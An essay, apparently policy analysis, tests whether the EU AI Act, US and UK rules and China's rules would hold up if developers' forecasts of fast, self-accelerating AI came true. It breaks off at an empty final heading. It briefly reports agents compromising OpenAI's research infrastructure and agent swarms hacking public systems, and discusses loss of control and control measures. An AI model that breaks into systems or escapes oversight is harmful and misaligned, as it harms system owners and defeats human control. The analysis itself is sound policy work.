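# How regulators' disbelief in near-term transformative AI shapes the rules they write

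## Forecasts, legal instruments and the test applied to them

Governments regulate how companies build, sell and use AI through statutes, executive orders, administrative rules and official guidance. Most rules specific to AI date from the 2020s. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and China, the United States and the United Kingdom have since issued their own instruments. The drafters mostly worked from kinds of law they already knew, such as product safety, consumer protection and the regulation of online content. Under those laws, a company finishes a product, puts it on sale and is then responsible for it.

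Over the same years, the companies building the most capable AI systems published forecasts that fit this picture badly. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, wrote to the White House science office: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which means before January 2029. The company compared such technology to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The EU had adopted its AI Act nine months earlier. According to the European Commission's public *AI Act* page, the law is based on the premise that most AI systems pose "limited to no risk" and that it should deal with the particular uses that pose more. The Commission's examples are a job applicant and a benefits claimant who cannot tell whether a system has treated them unfairly.

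The contrast is real, though not total. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the EU "scrambled to modify" its draft in 2023 to cover generative models. Most of the American state bills on the strongest models list loss of control among the dangers. But a writer in Lawfare complained that many state and federal proposals treat AI as "a static, uniform technology". It is hard to tell whether disbelief in the forecasts produced such rules, because that is a question about motives. Judging whether the rules would still work if the forecasts came true is easier, since it takes only the rules, some knowledge of how officials enforce them, and a clear statement of what the developers expect.

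### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A person can expect transformative AI within ten years and think superintelligence is a fantasy without contradiction. People who hold the ordinary-technology view expect AI to spread over decades, however important it is, and think familiar legal tools can govern it.

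Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear it because work on making AI follow human intentions might not keep up as everything else accelerates. The outcome they fear is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In EU law, general-purpose AI models are those that can perform a wide range of tasks, and the most capable are classed as posing "systemic risk". Legislators often identify such models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, written as a power of ten such as 10^25. Placing on the market is the EU term for first making a product or model available in the Union, which triggers most duties in product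 law. Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it later releases the model. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

### What the developers forecast

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that within ten years AI systems might conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Later forecasts gave earlier dates. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wrote that AI's capabilities would resemble those of a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

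In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic defined "powerful AI" by four properties:

- intellectual ability equal to or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- command of every interface open to a person doing digital work;
- the ability to reason through a complex task for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a very capable employee would;
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

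Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a web summary of the same submission, it dropped the hedge and said it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. The difference matters for judging the company's forecast, since that window has only just opened.

OpenAI chose narrower milestones. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the intern goal. By "intern" it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this judgment on its own measurements, which it calls preliminary.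 It still aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, and called this a reluctant view (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has tended to make conditional forecasts. According to Semafor, he argued in January 2026 that world-transforming AI could be two years away. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed regularity by which models improve as developers add computing power, held for another year or two. In September, however, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer, and that developers had to slow the pace at which they improved their models (Amodei, 2026).

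The most technical of these forecasts is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November. It proposes tracking progress by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a body of text, so lower is better. On OpenAI's current test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a rush of basic advances in model training is conceivable as soon as 2027. If he is right, AI's own research would produce some of the next gains, which is why Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* presented the post as a warning.

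Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, treated superintelligence as something to plan for and argued for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check that companies kept to it.

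These statements make different kinds of claim. March 2028 is a company's target for itself. Clark gave a personal probability, Amodei made a conditional forecast, and Pachocki said only that something was conceivable. None of them put a date on superintelligence. Companies that raise money on the promise of such systems also have a reason to describe them as near. The statements do share a rough date, between 2026 and 2030, and a mechanism, AI that speeds up the development of better AI.

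### The developers' scenario

These documents provide a test case, the developers' scenario. In this scenario, within a few years, AI does most AI research, companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can, AI agents act with little supervision, and capability rises faster than a legislature can pass and apply a law.

OpenAI's September figures give some idea of how close AI is to doing most AI research. They cover agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what breaks. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, so agents accounted for about three quarters of all hours worked. But hours overstate the agents' share of the research. OpenAI sorted their work with a scheme from the research institute Epoch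 AI, which splits AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced, and people set the priorities and chose which results to pursue. OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its usage figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. AI should therefore count as doing "most AI research" only when it also does most of the deciding and designing, and OpenAI's evidence shows that it doesn't yet. Clark's 60% estimate is for a stronger condition, AI research with no people involved.

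AI companies already routinely use models internally before release. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That incident did not depend on any sale to an outside customer. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to research environments with higher security. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. The promise would have little point unless Anthropic normally started using new models for that research immediately. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought two weeks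 so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

The evidence on human supervision is mixed. The top tenth of users in OpenAI's research organization each consume more than $7,000 worth of model output a day, and some researchers run four or more agents at once. One person probably couldn't read all of that output. But over the six months before the September post, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in at least once. In the scenario, agents work for days or weeks mostly without that help, like the capable employee Anthropic describes.

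How the forecasts compare with the legislative cycle depends on the legislature. The AI Act took 38 months from proposal to adoption, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared in the meantime. California was quicker. Its governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. Amodei wrote that AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill now before Congress, would take effect only 18 months after passage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher.

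Parts of the scenario can come true without the rest, so a rule that does not cover internal use has a gap today, whether or not AI ever takes over the research.

### The instruments

The rules that matter for frontier AI range from directly binding EU law to policy papers that oblige nobody.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Date | Legal force | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | Adoption June 2024; first duties February 2025 | Binding in all member states | Common rules for AI according to risk, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
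| EU | Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | July 2025 | Voluntary | A way for developers to show that they meet the Act's duties on such models |
| US (California) | SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Signature September 2025 | Binding state law | Disclosure of how developers guard against catastrophic harm |
| US (New York) | RAISE Act | Signature December 2025 | Binding state law | Safety protocols and incident reports for the most powerful models |
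| US (federal) | Executive order on a national AI policy framework | December 2025 | Binding on federal agencies | Pressure on state AI laws through lawsuits and funding conditions |
| US (federal) | Executive order on frontier models | June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Government access to models before release |
| US (federal) | Export control directive | 12 June 2026; models restored 1 July | Binding | A bar on access by non-US citizens to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models |
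| China | Interim measures on generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Binding | Duties for services open to the public, above all on content and training data |
| China | Labelling measures for AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | Binding | Visible and hidden marks on synthetic text, images, sound and video |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024; second version September 2025 | Guidance | A catalogue of AI risks and recommended responses |
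| UK | White paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* | March 2023 | Policy without legal force | Five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors |
| UK | AI Security Institute | November 2023; present name since February 2025 | Government body that relies on developers' cooperation | Tests of advanced models and research on their risks |

The American entries are the least settled. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026 that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which is law. Each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

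### The survival test

A provision survives the developers' scenario if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Does it cover the right systems, including models that a company uses but never sells?
2. Does it apply early enough, before the model can do the harm in question?
3. Does it require something that lowers the risk?
4. Can officials apply and enforce it in time, before newer models have made the case moot?

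A hypothetical law shows how the questions work. Suppose any company that sells access to an AI model must publish a summary of its safety tests within thirty days of the first sale, and a regulator can fine those that do not. This is a reasonable rule for a chatbot in 2023. In the developers' scenario, a company trains a model, keeps it in-house and uses it to develop the next one. Without a sale, the law does not cover the model. If the company does later sell access, the summary appears after months of internal use, during which agents may already have broken into the company's own systems. The requirement to publish might lead the company to test more carefully, or the summary might simply describe what it would have done anyway. If the regulator takes a year to investigate, it will fine the company over a model that has since been replaced two or three times. Moving the duty to the end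 of training would fix the coverage and timing but would not resolve the doubts about usefulness and enforcement.

The third question is the hardest to answer because it requires judging what reduces risk, and even people who accept the whole scenario disagree about that. Publishing a safety framework may restrain a company that fears embarrassment but not one that is falling behind its competitors. The other three questions are mostly about definitions, dates and procedures, which a reader can check against the text of the law and the record of its enforcement.

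Bank supervisors use a similar method when they suppose a deep recession, without predicting one, and ask which banks would still be solvent. A rule that passes the test is no evidence that the developers' scenario is likely, so a legislator who thinks the forecasts are sales talk can accept every result. A rule that fails may still be a good one. A ban on social scoring or a duty to label synthetic video may do exactly what its drafters wanted and have no bearing on a model that is rewriting its own training code. Failure counts against a rule only where a government relies on it to deal with the most capable systems. A rule strict enough to pass may also burden developers for no benefit if progress stalls.

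## What lawmakers have believed about advanced AI, 2021 to 2026

A legislature can pass a law that ignores internal use of AI, or that takes effect too late for the developers' scenario, even if none of its members disbelieve the forecasts. Members could vote for much the same bill for different reasons. Some may have heard that AI will soon do most AI research and judged the idea to be nonsense. Others may never have thought about it, because the people who came to see them talked about biased hiring software and deepfakes. Others may think the forecast is probably right but hold back because they fear losing a race with China, don't know what to require, or trust the companies to cope.

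Lawmakers who don't act on the forecast of near-term transformative AI would react differently to news depending on why. Good evidence of AI doing research ought to sway someone who rejected the forecast for lack of evidence. Someone who has never considered it may change quickly after one briefing or one alarming incident. But more evidence will have little effect on a politician who already believes the forecast and has other reasons for not acting on it.

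### What the surveys measured

The most useful evidence would be a poll asking members of Congress, British MPs or members of the European Parliament when they expect AI to match the best human researchers, but the two closest surveys don't do this. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships, but not state or federal politicians. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, which is a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements among experts. It appeared in December 2025, but the answers date from 2024.

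Two surveys of AI researchers offer a comparison with lawmakers' beliefs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the results of one on high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Salvaggio's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) cites the other, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

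| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | 524 local US officials, then 504 | Spring 2022, then May–June 2023 | Overall effect of AI up to 2100 | Negative: 35%, then 55%. Positive: 37%, then 22% |
| Hatz and colleagues | The same | The same | Should government regulate AI? | Yes: 56%, then 74% |
| Ojanen and colleagues | About 22 European experts, 5 of them policymakers | April–May 2024 | Impact and risk of AI over two decades, each on a five-point scale | 36% chose "transformative", the top grade of impact; 18% chose "extreme", the top grade of risk |
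| Ojanen and colleagues | The same | The same | Will AI develop too fast for governments over the next ten years? | 81% likely or very likely |
| Survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | AI researchers | 2023 | Date by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | Median 2047; the median a year earlier was 2060 |
| AAAI survey in Salvaggio | 475 AI researchers | Before March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |

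The local officials worried mostly about familiar harms. For the years 2025 to 2050, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. They disagreed about AI's effect on the national economy: 38% thought it would make the economy grow, 24% thought it would make it shrink, 16% expected no effect and 22% did not know. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to face any such decisions in the next few years. These answers suggest inattention much more than a considered rejection of the developers' forecasts. Regulation to make sure that "deployed" AI systems are safe had 72% support, but the question was worded as though rules apply to systems already in use. The answers are more than three years old.

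The Delphi percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The panel had only 22 members, so 36% is eight people and 18% is four, and Ojanen and colleagues do not report the five policymakers' answers separately. Because the horizon was two decades, someone who expected upheaval in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2043 could both answer "transformative". The comments clarify the panel's views a little, since several respondents wrote that near-term and medium-term risks to society worried them more than long-term existential ones. When asked to pick up to three of the most prominent risks to democratic societies, twelve people chose the concentration of power in AI companies and five chose the safety and security of advanced systems.

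Four in five of the panel expected AI to outpace governments, but only 9% thought it likely that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years. Most of these experts, who were close to European policy, therefore foresaw a gap and did not expect severe restrictions to close it. This doesn't quite amount to belief in the developers' scenario, since laws can lag behind ordinary technology too.

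The researchers' answers suggest that disbelief is not necessarily ignorance. A lawmaker who in 2022 expected human-level AI after the middle of the century agreed with the median specialist. A year later that median had moved by 13 years, which suggests the specialists did not hold it firmly. Answers also change a good deal with the wording of the question, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

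### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen (2025) gave the plainest statement of what the European Commission expected of AI around the time it drafted the AI Act. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, delivered on 20 May 2025, she recalled that during the negotiations on the current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She used AI as an example to argue that the EU should commit less of its money in advance, because nobody can tell what the next crisis or invention will be.

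The EU designed that budget in 2019 and 2020, shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it is a fair guess that the Act's drafters also thought they had about thirty years. It is only a guess, because Commission president von der Leyen was speaking from memory and for another purpose, and the budget and the Act had different authors. But the proposal fits such an expectation. One of the Delphi experts recalled that the proposal's use-by-use approach at first worked poorly for general-purpose models.

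The drafters expected technology to change and wanted the law to be "future-proof". Their main tool was technology neutrality, which means regulating uses and effects so that the text still applies when engineers switch to a new technique. But a neutral definition does not help much when the change is an AI system taking over the work of its own developers.

Von der Leyen went on to say in the May budget speech, "Now we expect this to happen already next year," presenting it as the Commission's own expectation. Three months earlier in Paris, she had attributed the same idea to others, saying "some expect" it (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked her to withdraw the statement in an open letter published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and summarized in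 MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that they also asked her to check companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, and *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) accused the Commission of "policymaking by speculation".

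The signatories traced her remark to public statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, TechCentral.ie reported. They had a point about her sources, since she offered no evidence of her own. Still, her claim has held up better than their criticism of it. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score, but the work of OpenAI's research agents by September 2026 lends it some support.

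In 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used the forecast that AI would reach human-level reasoning within a year to ask for a more flexible budget. Later that year, her Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law that would loosen parts of the AI Act. Someone who really expected human-level reasoning that soon might have hurried to tighten the rules on the most capable models. Von der Leyen seems to have accepted the forecast but treated it as a matter of competitiveness.

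Von der Leyen changed her tone in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, warning of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing dangers from self-improving models (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). She said chief executives of the most advanced companies were telling her to slow down on such models, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

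Von der Leyen's pledge was modest. In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a written list of her initiatives, the European Commission promises to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, traced the phrase to Amodei's essay, published four days before the speech, and noted that von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called her unusually direct but still wanted clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe will do if nobody can show that a system remains under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails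 while her Commission was working with the industry to deregulate. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to the idea, and the doubters pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

Von der Leyen took her view of advanced AI from the people who sell it, and like them she was optimistic in 2025 and alarmed in 2026. Her speeches are therefore good evidence that the forecasts had reached the top of the Commission, but not that its officials had examined them.

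### The United States

The White House in 2025 is the clearest case of rejection. It had received the developers' forecast in Anthropic's submission of March 2025. On 9 August David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He said the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a superintelligence. Sacks observed that the best models were scoring about the same on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were beginning to specialize, and he argued that none of this should happen if one model had taken off.

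This argument has some force against a take-off with a single winner. It is weaker against the developers' scenario, which needs no single winner. Five companies with similar models could all hand their research over to AI in the same year and keep overtaking one another, only faster. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes Sacks as writing that the race was dynamic and "this could change". His view had not changed by January 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), he treated calls for more safety infrastructure as a way of giving up the race.

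His colleague Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, described the race in September 2025 as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). Competing for market share makes sense if AI spreads like earlier technologies. Somebody who expected AI to automate its own development would care more about who reached that point first and in what condition.

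Officials in the administration disagreed, however. Vice President JD Vance had referred to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which developers reach AGI in 2027 and disaster soon follows. When one of its creators moved the date back, Krishnan complained publicly that he had been misled, Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, had called the scenario a work of fiction from the start. The episode shows that when a forecast names a date and the date slips, officials who were already doubtful feel entitled to drop the whole subject.

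Congress began to act on AI in September 2026. Early that month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products posed existential risks. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that within a week, Republicans and Democrats were working together on new initiatives and reviving old bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a federal program to evaluate AI systems. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer", they wrote.

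In their letter, the senators explained the change by citing recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. They said these incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about the havoc agents could cause. Forecasts had not removed those doubts. But the doubts were about hacking, and a senator could worry a great deal about rogue agents in 2026 without expecting superintelligence in 2030.

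The leadership did not follow. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and let the House leave for a six-week recess. In a post on 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also predicted that AI and data centers would be the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil or the internet. He appears to believe AI's economic effects will be close to transformative, but to reject the idea that humans could lose control of it. His executive order on "Super Intelligence" the same month complicates that reading.

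AI then became an issue in the November midterm elections, which gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. After the elections, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that two Democrats and a Republican were starting a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, the first to concentrate on the risks of advanced systems. According to the article, Senator Elissa Slotkin compares AI to nuclear power and wants a joint committee modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, said that his colleagues "are beginning to wake up" and wondered whether they would do so fast enough.

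Sanders's phrase implies that most lawmakers had been inattentive to the forecasts rather than hostile to them. That is probably right, though he is an advocate judging people he wants to recruit. Public statements from a few dozen politicians are also weak evidence of what the other several hundred believe. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, thinks their beliefs hardly matter. He argued that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and pay for campaigns, and he doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

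### The United Kingdom and China

British politicians considered superintelligence early and set it aside. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee reported that it had discussed machines far beyond human ability, but concluded that the real risks and opportunities were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" (quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). At the United Nations in 2019, Boris Johnson wondered aloud whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed directly. His government's 2021 AI strategy concentrated on bias, transparency and jobs, and put further work on catastrophic risks in a section at the end.

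After ChatGPT's release, British governments took the prospect of advanced AI seriously but did not legislate on it. In October 2023, days before he hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI. In the same speech he said that the UK would not rush to regulate. Instead, he set up what is now the AI Security Institute. That order of work is defensible, since a government that cannot measure a danger will struggle to write rules about it. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful systems, and its prime minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "the greatest force for change in the world right now". By July 2025 it had not delivered the law, as Ritchie and colleagues note.

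Chinese officials have published both a plan for using AI widely and a warning about its dangers. In the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for using AI across industry and public services, including more than 70% uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Those are the goals of a government that thinks of AI mainly as a technology to deploy. But the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 lists, among possible future risks, AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Few Western governments have described this risk so bluntly in an official document. The framework gives no timeline for when such AI might arrive. Trump wrote in his September post that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Because Trump opposes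 regulation and was paraphrasing a rival, his post is weak evidence of what Xi thinks.

### The complaint that policymakers believe too much

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist, wrote in March 2025 that policymakers were too ready to believe in AGI. He argued that leaders facing many hard problems want the cure-all that AI companies are selling, and that "when policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it". One of his examples was a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Salvaggio counted half a dozen meanings of AGI in their conversation, ending with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a definition he thought would also cover a pocket calculator. He also worried that governments would put off decisions, such as those on energy and climate, in the hope that AGI would make them easier.

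His complaint about definitions is sound, and it matters most to legislators who have to write one into a statute. His evidence that AGI is far off is weaker. The AAAI survey was about scaling up current approaches. A researcher can doubt that method and still expect somebody to find a better one soon, so the 76% figure does not support the claim in his title that most researchers think AGI isn't imminent.

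Salvaggio is mostly discussing public money and industrial policy, so his view conflicts less than it seems to with the complaint that regulators don't take the forecasts seriously. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, likewise argues that the promise of AGI biases many policy debates. In those debates, belief in AGI is treated as a reason to build data centers and remove obstacles. A government that expects a decisive technology within three years may conclude that it must restrain the companies or that it must help them win, and von der Leyen partly drew both conclusions within sixteen months.

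The survey of local American officials supports the same conclusion. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar benefits and harms from AI. In 2023, 84% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans wanted government to regulate it, and party explained their policy preferences better than it explained their expectations. Knowing when legislators expect AGI would therefore be a poor way to predict their votes without also knowing what they think government should do about it.

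## The case for regulating AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who have studied AI developers' forecasts closely, have made the fullest case against basing laws on them. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argues that keeping control requires no drastic policy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. In a Seoul keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The two therefore expect transformative AI, but over decades, and they think superintelligence as people usually describe it is an incoherent idea.

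They suspect that many people already hold some version of this view without having spelled it out, because it seems like the default. That would fit the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in which local American officials seemed inattentive.

### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which firms reorganize and laws and habits change. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed, and most of the effects on society come only with diffusion, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause sudden change in the later stages or in society.

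Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the productivity statistics showed little benefit. Factory owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric one without changing the rest of the building. The gains came when they redesigned factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

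These figures are more than two years old. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal from 2026, also objects to the essay's comparison with personal computers, because search, social media and smartphones became widely used within years. It adds that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. This is true but barely weakens the essay's argument, since slow institutions delay the effects of any technology. The bigger problem is that a national average hides differences between workplaces. Agents already account for most of the hours worked in OpenAI's research organization, the kind of workplace where fast adoption matters most to the developers' scenario.

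Adoption is slower still where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A sepsis detection tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

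Learning from experience is also slow when the experience is dangerous. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expose them to real roads only gradually. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra restated this limit as two delays, one because developers must wait for real-world data and the other because people may not want to be test subjects.

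Narayanan's group has since found that, over about two years of models from three frontier developers, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might fail at random on any task. A hospital could use an agent that failed predictably but not one that failed at random, yet the benchmarks the group examined gave both the same score.

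Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation, including American supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act, often enforces the limits on how fast AI is adopted. Their forecast of slow adoption therefore depends partly on rules that governments can relax. The European Commission, for example, proposed relaxing parts of the AI Act in its Digital Omnibus.

### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that this must end in loss of control, because they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. For example, an AI system that can plan a bank transfer still needs access to the account to carry it out.

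People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. They hope instead that alignment, which means making AI pursue what its developers or users intend, will keep a powerful system from doing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the system from gaining that power. They consider alignment brittle, particularly against misuse, because a model often lacks the information needed to identify a harmful request. A request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the better defenses are email filters, browser warnings and trained staff.

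Narayanan and Kapoor list many other forms of control. Auditors can test a system before and during use. Monitors can alert a person when its behavior changes, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a set threshold. "Least privilege", a principle from computer security, gives each program only the access its task requires. Designers can also make an agent's actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

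They also argue that people using AI will keep up with AI acting alone, except in a few fields like chess where speed is decisive. In many other fields, they think chance limits performance and trained people are already close to that limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that judging people and AI together credits people with every improvement in AI. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov was still promoting teams of humans and computers in 2017, about four years after the human had stopped contributing, by the rebuttal's account. The rebuttal also cites protein structure prediction, where speed was not the obstacle. Accuracy there had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Some limits are real, such as Narayanan's own examples of long-range weather forecasts and clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years. But the protein case suggests that a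 long plateau in human performance is poor evidence of such a limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have a business reason to control their AI systems, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors, and that regulation can fill the gaps. In self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that frontier developers are in a race, and that a company which trusts only itself to build superintelligence safely has even more reason to hurry. The car example also depends on visible accidents and on a regulator that can revoke a license, and no government yet licenses the training of frontier models.

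### The laws that follow

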